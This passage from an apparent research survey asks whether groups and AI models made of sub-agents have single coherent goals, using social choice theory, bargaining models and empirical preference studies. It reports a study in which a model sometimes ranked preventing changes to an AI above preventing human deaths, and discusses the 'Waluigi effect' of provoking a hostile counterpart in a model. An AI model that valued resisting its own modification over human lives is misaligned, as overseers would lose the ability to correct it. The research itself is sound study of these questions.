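The proof uses decisive sets. A set of members is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, whatever the other members think. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Cato notes that most proofs then take two steps, one showing that a set that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair, and one showing that a decisive set always contains a smaller decisive set.

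The spreading step starts with a set of members that gets its way on release over delay when everyone else wants the opposite. Suppose its members rank release > delay > shelve, and everyone else puts delay first, with the other two options in either order. The group ranks release above delay, by assumption, and delay above shelving, because everybody does. To avoid a cycle, it must also rank release above shelving, even if everyone outside the set prefers shelving. By independence, opinions of delay can't affect this comparison, so the set always gets its way on release over shelving. Similar arguments extend its power to every other pair of options.

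The shrinking step starts with any decisive set of two or more members, divided into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options as product does, the other ranks them as safety does, and everyone outside the set ranks them as research does. Both parts prefer delay to shelving, so the group does too. The group must then either rank release above shelving or not.

If the group ranks release above shelving, the part that ranks like product has got its way against everyone else, so by the spreading step it is decisive on its own. If not, the group ranks shelving at least as high as release. Since it ranks delay above shelving, it must also rank delay above release. Only the part that ranks like safety agrees, so that part is decisive on its own. Either way a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the argument leads to a single person, whom Arrow called a dictator. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*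 (2021) instead proves that if two sets are decisive, the members they have in common are also a decisive set, which leads to a single person too.

We might try asking for less coherence. Someone may not taste the difference one more grain of sugar makes to their coffee, but still taste the difference between ten grains and a thousand. Perhaps a group's indifference could work the same way, as long as the group prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) proves that this helps very little. If we keep all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, the only possible procedures are oligarchies, in which a fixed set of people (just one, in a dictatorship) decides any issue on which they are unanimous. When these people disagree, the group as a whole is indifferent.

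Suppose product and safety are the lab's oligarchs. They both prefer delay to shelving, so the lab does too. They disagree about release and each blocks the other, so the lab is indifferent between release and delay, and between release and shelving. The research group's opinion doesn't affect these results. Piggins (2017), in *Sen’s proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that the spreading step still works under the weaker requirement, while the shrinking step needs the stronger one. An oligarchy therefore resembles a winning faction as long as its members agree. When they disagree, each has a veto, and the bargain view may describe them better.

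### Whether a coherent will must be somebody's

The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Defenders of the faction view can argue similarly that a group has no consistent ranking to act on unless one member always gets their way.

The theorem supports less than this, partly because an Arrow dictator needn't have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win. His preferences therefore always match the committee's, which formally makes him its dictator, although he is only a follower. The example works because Zelig never disagrees with both other members. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator must prevail even when everyone else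 disagrees, which is much closer to what the faction view means by winning.

The theorem also covers every combination of rankings that members could hold, but a real lab encounters only a few. A lab that has been consistent over ten decisions may never have faced a cycle. If so, its consistency gives us no reason to look for a dictator.

Arrow originally concluded, in words Dourado quotes, that the satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed ranking stands regardless of what the members want. It fails weak Pareto because the group may rank one option above another that every member prefers. This happened when the lab's policy required its reviewers to hold the release even though they unanimously opposed doing so. Proponents of the unified view can therefore accept the theorem and say that an organised group's rules impose its goals.

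The economist James Buchanan objected that we have no reason to expect a group to have the kind of ranking a person has. Arrow replied that without one, a group's choices would depend on the path taken to them, as the lab's do. This is a good reason for a group to want a ranking, but it doesn't show that every group has one. Gibbard argues in a companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), that Arrow's own case for independence undermines the assumption that one fixed ranking lies behind all of a group's choices. A group without such a ranking could still choose sensibly from whatever options it has.

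### Escapes from the theorem

Preferences often have more structure than an unrestricted domain requires. If we arrange the options in a line from release through delay to shelving, a group's ranking is single-peaked when the group likes options less the farther they are from its favourite in either direction. The product and safety groups have single-peaked rankings, but research doesn't, because it ranks delay, the middle option, last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. If research came to prefer delay to release, with shelving still first, all three groups would have single-peaked rankings. The lab would then rank delay first, shelving second and release last, as the safety group does.

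The safety group's apparent victory depends on disagreement between the research and product groups. While those two stay at opposite ends, the lab would follow the safety group if it moved to either end. But if research adopted the product group's ranking, the lab would release the model whatever the safety group wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, so a group may become coherent by talking, without anyone taking charge.

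Another escape is to measure how strongly each group feels. Suppose each group gives its favourite option ten points and the others fewer:

| | Release | Delay | Shelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Research | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 17 |

Delay now wins, and there is no cycle. But if the product group's points counted double, because the whole lab depends on its sales, release would win with 26 points to delay's 25 and shelving's 17. The economist Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to avoid Arrow's theorem unless we can also compare them between people. Whoever decides how much each group's points count may then decide the result. Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns weighted sums of this kind, belongs with the bargain view.

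Members can also grade the options, say from excellent to terrible, and the group can rank them by their median grades. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, and Arrow accepted late in life that his theorem didn't cover it. But members must mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for awarding grades are very different, the impossibility returns in a slightly different form.

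The remaining way out is to drop independence. In the Borda count, each voter gives three points to their first choice among three options, two to the second and one to the third. In the lab's cycle, all three options tie at six points. If the research group then proposes a fourth option, deleting the model, and all three groups rank it just below shelving, the tie breaks. With four points for a first choice, shelving gets nine points, delay eight, release seven and deletion six. The research group gets its favourite, shelving, by adding an option that nobody prefers to it. Voters can also misreport their rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to this criticism that his scheme was intended for honest people.

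All these ways around Arrow's theorem allow a group to be coherent without a dictator, so coherence alone is poor evidence that one faction has won. They also give people new ways to win, by setting the exchange rate, choosing the list of options or giving false answers. The faction view is stronger as advice to look for people who do these things than as a consequence of the theorem.

### Factions, constraints and accidents

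A faction is usually a group itself, so we can ask again whether its goals are its own or only those of whoever won within it. The safety group might be twenty people who agree on a delay but disagree about which faults to repair first. Defenders of the faction view can fairly reply that this regress stops wherever members agree. All twenty want a delay, so there are no conflicting preferences to combine. But then we can attribute to the winners only the aims they share, and their victory explains why the lab delayed the model but not what it did with the extra months.

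The regress may also continue inside individuals. Suppose someone compares three jobs by pay, interest and location, and prefers whichever of two jobs is better on more counts. The mathematician Kenneth May pointed out in 1954 that such a person can prefer the first job to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, just as a majority can. If Arrow's theorem showed that a coherent group's will must be one member's, it would seem also to show that a coherent person's will must come from a single criterion, which hardly anyone believes.

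The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply in this way to a person's moral values. Each value's ranking of the options is fixed, so the person doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible ranking. This may preserve the contrast between people and groups, but only for groups whose members' preferences vary freely. A safety department's role may lead it to rank delay above release for almost any model that fails its tests. The more a department's role fixes its preferences, the more it resembles one of Hurley's values, and the less reason there is to require a procedure that handles every possible disagreement.

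Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, questioned whether they have goals that any one party could win. In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), he argued that decisions usually have to satisfy many constraints at once, and that it makes more sense to call the whole set the goal than any one of them. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* applies this to profit, saying that a firm must earn some critical amount, after which other goals take priority. The lab might have to pass its safety tests, meet a sales target and free its computers by the end of the year. Different groups supplied these constraints, and perhaps nobody chose them as a set.

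Simon's view of an organisation's goals as a set of constraints describes much of organisational life better than the faction view does, but it still allows a faction to win, because several options often satisfy every constraint. Suppose any release date from April to September would be acceptable. If the product group starts with the earliest date and stops at the first acceptable one, the lab releases the model in April. If the safety group starts with the latest date and works backwards, the lab waits until September. Simon noted that the constraints people use to search for options look more like goals than those they use only to check them. A faction can also win when the constraints conflict. If the lab can't complete its tests without missing its sales target, whoever decides which requirement to relax has won something that isn't on the list of constraints.

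Sometimes, however, nobody wins, as in the cases Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen described in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). Their model applies to organisations in which people don't have clear preferences, don't understand well how their work produces results, and come and go from one decision to the next. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing then arrive more or less independently, and a decision depends on which of them happen to coincide. The lab might delay its model because the head of product was on holiday, an engineer wanted to try a new testing tool, and the release meeting was the only one on the calendar. The model also allows for decisions that solve no problem, because people make them before anyone has raised one or after people have taken the problems to another meeting.

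A determined faction can exploit disorder in how decisions are made, for instance by attending every meeting when others don't. If the safety group gets its way across many meetings with different people present, luck is a poor explanation. If no group's preferences predict the results better than the attendance list does, the faction view doesn't explain them. Cohen, March and Olsen's evidence came from a computer simulation and observations of universities. It shows that decisions without winners are possible, but not how common they are in companies.

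ymdarake argues that all three conditions apply to teams of AI agents, since users give ambiguous instructions, even the orchestrator can't tell exactly what each agent is capable of, and sub-agents appear and disappear as the work proceeds. This is an analogy rather than a finding. In many teams the orchestrator decides which agents exist and when, so participation may look fluid to the sub-agents while it remains under one agent's control.

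## The view that a group's goals are a bargain among sub-agents

A faction that wins every formal decision still needs the losing side to do its share of the work. If the hypothetical lab's safety group dictated every release date, the product group could put less effort into sales, and its best people could leave. According to the bargain view, this is why each sub-agent keeps some influence over the group's goals.

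The view is most persuasive when the parties care about different things. Suppose the lab has finished a conversational model and a coding model. The product group wants to release both but cares most about the conversational model. The safety group wants to delay both but worries most about the coding model.

| Result | Worth to product | Worth to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Release both | 8 | 0 |
| Delay both | 0 | 8 |
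| Release the conversational model, delay the coding model | 6 | 6 |

If the groups tossed a coin for control of both decisions, each could expect 4. Both do better if each gives way on the model it cares less about. The lab's resulting policy is lenient about conversation and strict about code, and neither group would have written it alone. Someone looking for a winning faction would see each group win once and might miss that each won the decision it cared more about.

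Supporters can also treat the rival views as special cases. If one sub-agent has all the leverage, it gets everything it wants from the bargain, and the faction view describes the group well. If the bargain lasts long enough for people to write it into rules and forget who asked for what, it starts to look like the group's own goal. This breadth is a weakness, since almost any behaviour could result from some bargain. To rule anything out, the view needs an account of how sub-agents with given aims and leverage would settle.

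### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known account in 1955. He described each person's aims by utilities, which are numbers for how much the person wants each outcome. If someone is indifferent between a certain delay and a coin toss between release and shelving, delay has a utility halfway between those of release and shelving. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising expected utility. One of these conditions, independence, is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

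Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group meets these conditions, that the group meets them too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The proof starts from the assumption that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. The members and the group also value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, so a 50-50 gamble between two options has a utility halfway between theirs for each member and for the group. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

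One way around Arrow's theorem is to take into account how strongly members feel. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the members' weights, so bargaining power can determine them. Suppose two sub-agents have agreed on weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and face three options.

| Option | First sub-agent | Second sub-agent | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

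The group always picks A. Someone who watched it do so a thousand times would probably conclude that the first sub-agent rules and the second doesn't count, although the second has almost half the weight. A negotiated goal can therefore look exactly like a faction's victory. Changing the weights wouldn't make option C, the compromise, win, because the larger of two weights that add up to one is always at least 0.5.

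The second sub-agent's influence shows only when the options change. If the group is offered an option D, worth 0.9 to the first sub-agent and 0.2 to the second, D scores 0.557 and the group switches to it. A group ruled by the first sub-agent alone would stay with A. The group sides with the second sub-agent whenever that sub-agent's gain is more than about 1.04 times the first one's loss, so the best decisions to check for a hidden bargain are those the apparent winner hardly cares about.

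The example also shows that a bargain does not always shift modestly when its members change. If the weights moved from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the group would switch from A to B, and the first sub-agent would go from getting everything to getting nothing. When a group has only a few options, a gradual change in leverage can have no visible effect for years and then flip the group's choice, which can look like a sudden takeover by one faction.

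### Nash bargaining and the coin flip

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the option with the largest product of gains, measuring each party's gain from what it would get if the talks failed. If both sub-agents get nothing without a deal, options A and B each have a product of zero, while C has 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Nash's rule therefore picks C, which Harsanyi's group never chooses.

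If the parties may also use chance, they can do better than C. A fair coin flip between A and B gives each an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The odds shift in favor of a sub-agent that has a better fallback if there is no deal. If the first sub-agent could get 0.3 on its own and the second still nothing, Nash's rule would give A a probability of 65% and B 35%, so that each gains 0.35 over its fallback. The rule also doesn't require comparing utilities between parties, because multiplying one party's utilities by ten doesn't change which option has the largest product.

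Harsanyi's group never prefers the coin flip to both A and B. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it values A at 0.51 and the flip at 0.50, so it prefers A. With equal weights, it is indifferent between A, B and the flip. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer the flip because it is fair. Such a group violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. One of the main disagreements about the bargain view is whether this makes the group incoherent or shows that groups shouldn't be required to satisfy independence.

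By one standard for attributing goals, a group that settles its disputes by lot has members with goals but no goal of its own. A reviewer of Jan Kulveit's dialogue on hierarchical agency proposed a small model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. The reviewer attributes a goal to a choice only if some beliefs and utilities would make it the single best one. If both players flip, we can attribute a goal to each of them separately. Each might want to match the other's coin and believe that the other would foresee and avoid any definite choice. But we can't attribute a goal to the pair, because no ranking of the four possible results makes a random mixture of them better than the best single result. If both choose heads, the pair can have a goal.

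### Coalitional and hierarchical agency

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks a weighted sum is too rigid to describe how sub-agents cooperate. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities means giving all the cake to Alice, giving it all to Bob, or treating every split as equally good, in which case the smallest incentive decides who gets it. None of these reliably gives both of them a share. They could toss a coin, but then the loser would gain by breaking the agreement.

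In 2025 Ngo proposed an alternative he calls coalitional agency. On this account, an agent consists of sub-agents that cooperate and compete, and these consist of smaller sub-agents. The sub-agents can't foresee every decision they will face, so they bargain over how to make decisions instead of over the decisions themselves. Each will want a procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that every party does best by following it honestly, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. A lab might make each group solely responsible for one kind of decision, let the groups vote between two options, or let one group choose who decides.

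A procedure of this kind needn't have beliefs or goals, even if everyone who uses it does. Ngo tries to supply them using active inference, a neuroscience theory in which a goal is a belief so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. He suggests that sub-agents could combine their predictions through a betting market, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values. He favours deciding the vote by drawing one ballot at random, so that a sub-agent with 40% of the votes gets its favourite 40% of the time. This gives opponents a reason to compromise. Two sub-agents with equal votes each expect 0.5 from the draw, so they would reject option C above but accept a compromise worth 0.6 to each. If idealised bargaining led to something like this arrangement, we could call the market's prices the group's beliefs and the vote's result its goals. Ngo describes all of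 this as tentative.

Kulveit makes the related demand that any theory of hierarchical agency describe wholes and parts in the same terms. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails because a contract isn't an agent. Wholes and parts need the same terms because levels affect one another in both directions. For instance, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, and a whole may become more of an agent at its parts' expense. A contract can't want anything from the people who signed it or join a larger coalition as a member.

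Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and players of board games each understood part of it but nobody had the mathematics. He hopes for a theory precise enough to define what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. He thinks some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while others look for arrangements that serve all their desires. This difference within a person closely matches the difference between the faction view and the bargain view of groups.

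### The committee with vetoes

The usual argument for treating a capable system as a single maximiser is that any other kind of system wastes resources. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started, but poorer. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth pointed out that this argument doesn't rule out a committee whose members can each veto any change. Such a committee may have no complete ranking of its options, but it never accepts a change that leaves a member worse off, so nobody can draw it into such a cycle. Wentworth's examples include financial markets, which can be hard to exploit even though no single set of preferences explains their prices.

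Suppose the lab's product and safety groups form such a committee, with the same rankings as before (release > delay > shelve for product, delay > shelve > release for safety). If the lab has shelved the model, both groups agree to change this to a delay. Safety vetoes any move from delay to release, and product vetoes any move from release to delay. The lab therefore has no preference between release and delay, and keeps whichever it started with. An observer who didn't know where it had started might attribute either goal to it.

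Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members of such a committee would gain by giving up some of their vetoes. Suppose that one of two proposals will come up next month, with equal probability. One is to release a minor model early, which product values at 3 and safety at −1. The other is to test a major model for longer, which safety values at 3 and product at −1. If both keep their vetoes, neither proposal can pass. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each can expect to gain 1 (half of 3 minus half of 1).

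Every contract like this fills a gap in the committee's ranking. The lab now accepts an early release that its safety group dislikes, because the release benefits the product group more than it harms the safety group. Once the members have made all the contracts that benefit both, the committee acts like a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. On this argument, the members of a committee with vetoes haven't finished bargaining.

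But the members have to foresee the proposals and keep their word even when they lose the random draw. They also have to agree on the probabilities. Suppose the safety group thinks there is an 80% chance that tests will find a serious fault, while the product group thinks the chance is 20%. They could agree that the safety group controls the release if the tests find a fault and the product group controls it otherwise. Each group then thinks it has an 80% chance of being in control, so both like the deal. Andrew Critch showed that bargainers with different forecasts do best by betting their influence this way, so the weights shift towards whoever predicted better. A fixed weighted sum doesn't describe such a group. One side has complete control after the tests, and only the earlier agreement shows that it didn't seize power.

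### Whether coalitions collapse into rule by one leader

If members gain by merging their aims into one, they might as well appoint a single leader to pursue that aim, and the bargain would then only explain where the aim came from. Critics of Ngo's proposal have made similar arguments. One said that if Alice and Bob care only about the amount of cake, they should build an agent that gives it all to whoever takes fewer resources to supply. Either may end up with nothing, but if each is equally likely to win and the winner gets more than twice what each would get under equal sharing, both gain on average. Another critic argued that an individual could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse, without having a coalition inside it.

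Ngo accepts that the first deal is good in the ideal case but thinks it fails in practice. Each party has an incentive to misstate how hard it is to supply. A party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to abandon the deal. Outsiders can also exploit the arrangement. For example, an ally of Alice's could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's resources towards feeding Alice. In the standard theory these problems are details, but Ngo takes them as evidence that the theory leaves out something fundamental about how agents combine.

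His answer is strong for companies, where people can lie about what they want and can resign. It is weaker for a team of AI agents whose developer can read their messages and replace any agent that breaks the deal. It also doesn't rule out a leader taking power without anybody's agreement. A leader who listens to everyone is harder to classify. Her choices still reflect the bargain if the others can remove her. If they can't, the bargain lasts only as long as she wants it, and the faction view describes the lab at least as well.

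### Latent sub-agents in a single model

The discussion so far treats each sub-agent as having a single will, but a single AI model may not have one. Kulveit suggests that training on several goals might produce a model composed of smaller parts, such as one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025; ICML 2026) develops a mathematical theory of such latent sub-agents.

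They represent a sub-agent as a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome, and assume that it favours the outcomes it considers likely. This suits language models, which assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text and learn to give high probability to the one that actually followed. The whole model's probabilities are then a combination of its sub-agents' probabilities. Linear pooling takes their weighted average, which amounts to picking one sub-agent at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling raises each sub-agent's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to one. Taking logarithms turns this into Harsanyi's weighted sum, with the logarithm of each probability as the utility.

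For example, suppose a model can answer a question, ask for clarification or refuse, and contains two sub-agents with equal weight.

| | Answer | Clarify | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sub-agent | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Second sub-agent | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Lee and colleagues score each sub-agent by the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcomes that occur. Either sub-agent would score −0.375 if it acted alone. Both score worse under the linear pool, at −0.417, but better under the logarithmic pool, at −0.360. They gain because the logarithmic pool makes the answer they both want more likely, which more than makes up for the extra chance of the outcome each likes least.

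Lee and colleagues proved that every member can gain under logarithmic pooling only if there are at least three outcomes. To see why two aren't enough, suppose the model can only answer or refuse. The pool's probability of answering lies between those of the two sub-agents. The sub-agent with the higher probability gains from the reduction only if its own probability was below one half, and the other gains from the increase only if its own was above one half. Both can't be true, because the higher probability would then be below the lower one. With linear pooling, no member can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. Even with logarithmic pooling and many outcomes, some sets of sub-agents can't all gain under any weights. A sub-agent may also gain from joining a pool while one of its own parts loses.

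The theory meets Kulveit's demand, since the parts and the whole are all sets of probabilities. But it treats a goal as only a set of probabilities, and a weather forecaster can give rain a probability of 90% without wanting it to rain. Lee and colleagues also proved that anyone can split any model's probabilities into as many different sub-agents as they like, so such a split is no evidence that the model contains competing wills. They note that the sub-agents needn't correspond to circuits or personalities that a researcher could find. Their theory sets limits on coalitions, if models do contain them.

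One of these limits concerns the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous double of the video game hero Luigi, in which training a model to be helpful seems to make it easier to provoke a hostile counterpart. Lee and colleagues show that if developers give a benevolent sub-agent more weight but keep the model's overall behaviour almost the same, something must offset the change. If there is only one opposed sub-agent and the friendly ones keep their weight, the opposed one must gain weight. This result depends on overall behaviour staying nearly fixed, and whether real training meets that condition is an empirical question.

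### Evidence for coherent preferences

If a model contains many sub-agents that haven't reconciled their goals, its preferences should contradict each other. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models for such contradictions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked the models which of two they preferred. They repeated each question with the options reversed, then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation.

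Mazeika and colleagues checked models' preferences among three outcomes at a time for cycles like the one in the lab's majority votes. Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

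These results are evidence against the idea that rival sub-agents take turns at random. A model could still contain several sub-agents, because sub-agents that had settled on fixed weights would also produce no cycles and would value gambles in the same way. The weights would appear as exchange rates. For example, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference its developers presumably didn't intend.

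In the original experiment, models stated their preferences but didn't have to act on them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. Several models were strongly biased towards options because of their position on the page, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this. They also report that concurrent work on revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence.

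Another test was whether the preferences motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models. The utilities they fitted correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

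| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Explicit plea for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The judges were other AI models that didn't know which prompt had produced which text. They preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome at a rate indistinguishable from chance, although the models that wrote the texts clearly could write better or worse when the prompt gave them other reasons to. A goal is supposed to explain what an agent does to bring something about. On this evidence, a consistent ranking of outcomes isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, at least where the model can pursue an outcome only by writing well.

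In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes stays the same when its task changes. Five models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no stated context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings stayed broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared preventing changes to an AI with preventing one death in each of seven world regions. It ranked preventing the changes higher for six regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

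This resembles Cyert and March's firm, which pursues inconsistent goals by attending to them at different times. If sub-agents gain and lose influence depending on the task, a model could be consistent within each context and still have no fixed weighting of its sub-agents' goals. But Trhlik and colleagues point out that their experiment can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. In the second case, the model would be like a speechwriter who argues differently for different clients without having conflicting goals.

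### Evidence of incoherence on long tasks

Choosing between two sentences takes a moment, whereas an agent may work for hours. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail on longer tasks fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

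error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and the score is closer to 1 if it picks a different wrong answer each time.

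Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty alone could explain this, because hard questions take longer and lead to more varied mistakes. They therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question and found more incoherence in the long ones, although both were right about equally often. This comparison removes differences between questions, but a model may reason longer because it has become confused, so the length may not cause the incoherence.

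Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

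Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure can't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, even though it makes almost no errors. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments leave other conclusions open.

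The objection is a good one because the share of variance also rises when a model makes fewer systematic mistakes. Most of the tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training hadn't given the models a seriously wrong objective for these tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a model with such an objective would do. The models also date from the first half of 2025, and later models can work on their own for much longer.

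The findings on coherent preferences and on long tasks are compatible, since a person can have settled preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes on a long job. The bargain view depends on how a model's attempts vary. A model that pursues one aim throughout one attempt and a conflicting aim throughout the next may well contain sub-agents that haven't reached a bargain. But if a model makes a different slip each time and no aim explains the slips, there is no bargain to find. The measure Hägele and colleagues use can give both models the same score.

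## How to test whether a group acts as one agent

The claim that a group acts as one agent is partly a prediction about what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, so its past behaviour is rarely enough to test the claim. An experimenter has to change something and watch how the group responds. AI safety researchers have made this idea precise, at first for single agents.

### Agents as systems that adapt

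*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning the rule it acts on, if its actions had different effects. This separates agents from things that achieve a result by accident. In the paper's example, a rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve does, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

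Suppose a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, and lets it learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. If the experimenter then makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, this shows that it cared about its position only as a means to cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that changes one feature of a system at a time, holds the rest fixed, and infers which variables are decisions and which are goals.

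The algorithm can miscount the agents in a group. In one example, a human and a robot share a goal, but only the human can observe it. The algorithm reports a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error.

### When many agents make one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They start from a causal game, a diagram of the decisions each participant makes, what those decisions affect and what each participant wants. In the invented lab's game, the product, safety and research groups vote to decide whether the lab releases, delays or shelves its model, and each group cares about the result. Every variable also has a mechanism, the rule or set of probabilities that determines its value. The safety group's mechanism is its policy, such as voting for delay whenever tests find a fault. The mechanism for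 sales is how customers respond to a release.

A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it adopts a policy that a rational agent with that utility function could adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly take "rational" to mean a best response, the policy with the highest expected utility when everyone else's policy is held fixed. This is demanding because the decision-maker must change its policy whenever a change in the other mechanisms makes that policy irrational. A product group that votes for release out of habit looks like a revenue maximiser as long as releases raise revenue. If customers began to punish early releases and the group kept voting the same way, it would fail the test.

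The test is useful only if the utility function rules out some behaviour. If every outcome has the same value, every policy is a best response, and even a rock counts as rational. As with Dennett's lectern, describing the rock as an agent in this way predicts nothing about what it will do. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, but a lab that rewrote its release rule whenever the weather changed would still pass if it were given a constant utility function.

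A one-agent model of the lab replaces the three groups with a single decision-maker. To compare it with the original, we need a dictionary that translates the groups' votes into the lab's decision, and changes in the groups' circumstances into changes in the lab's. The model is a faithful abstraction if, for every change the dictionary covers,

translation of (the groups' response to the change) = the single agent's response to (translation of the change)

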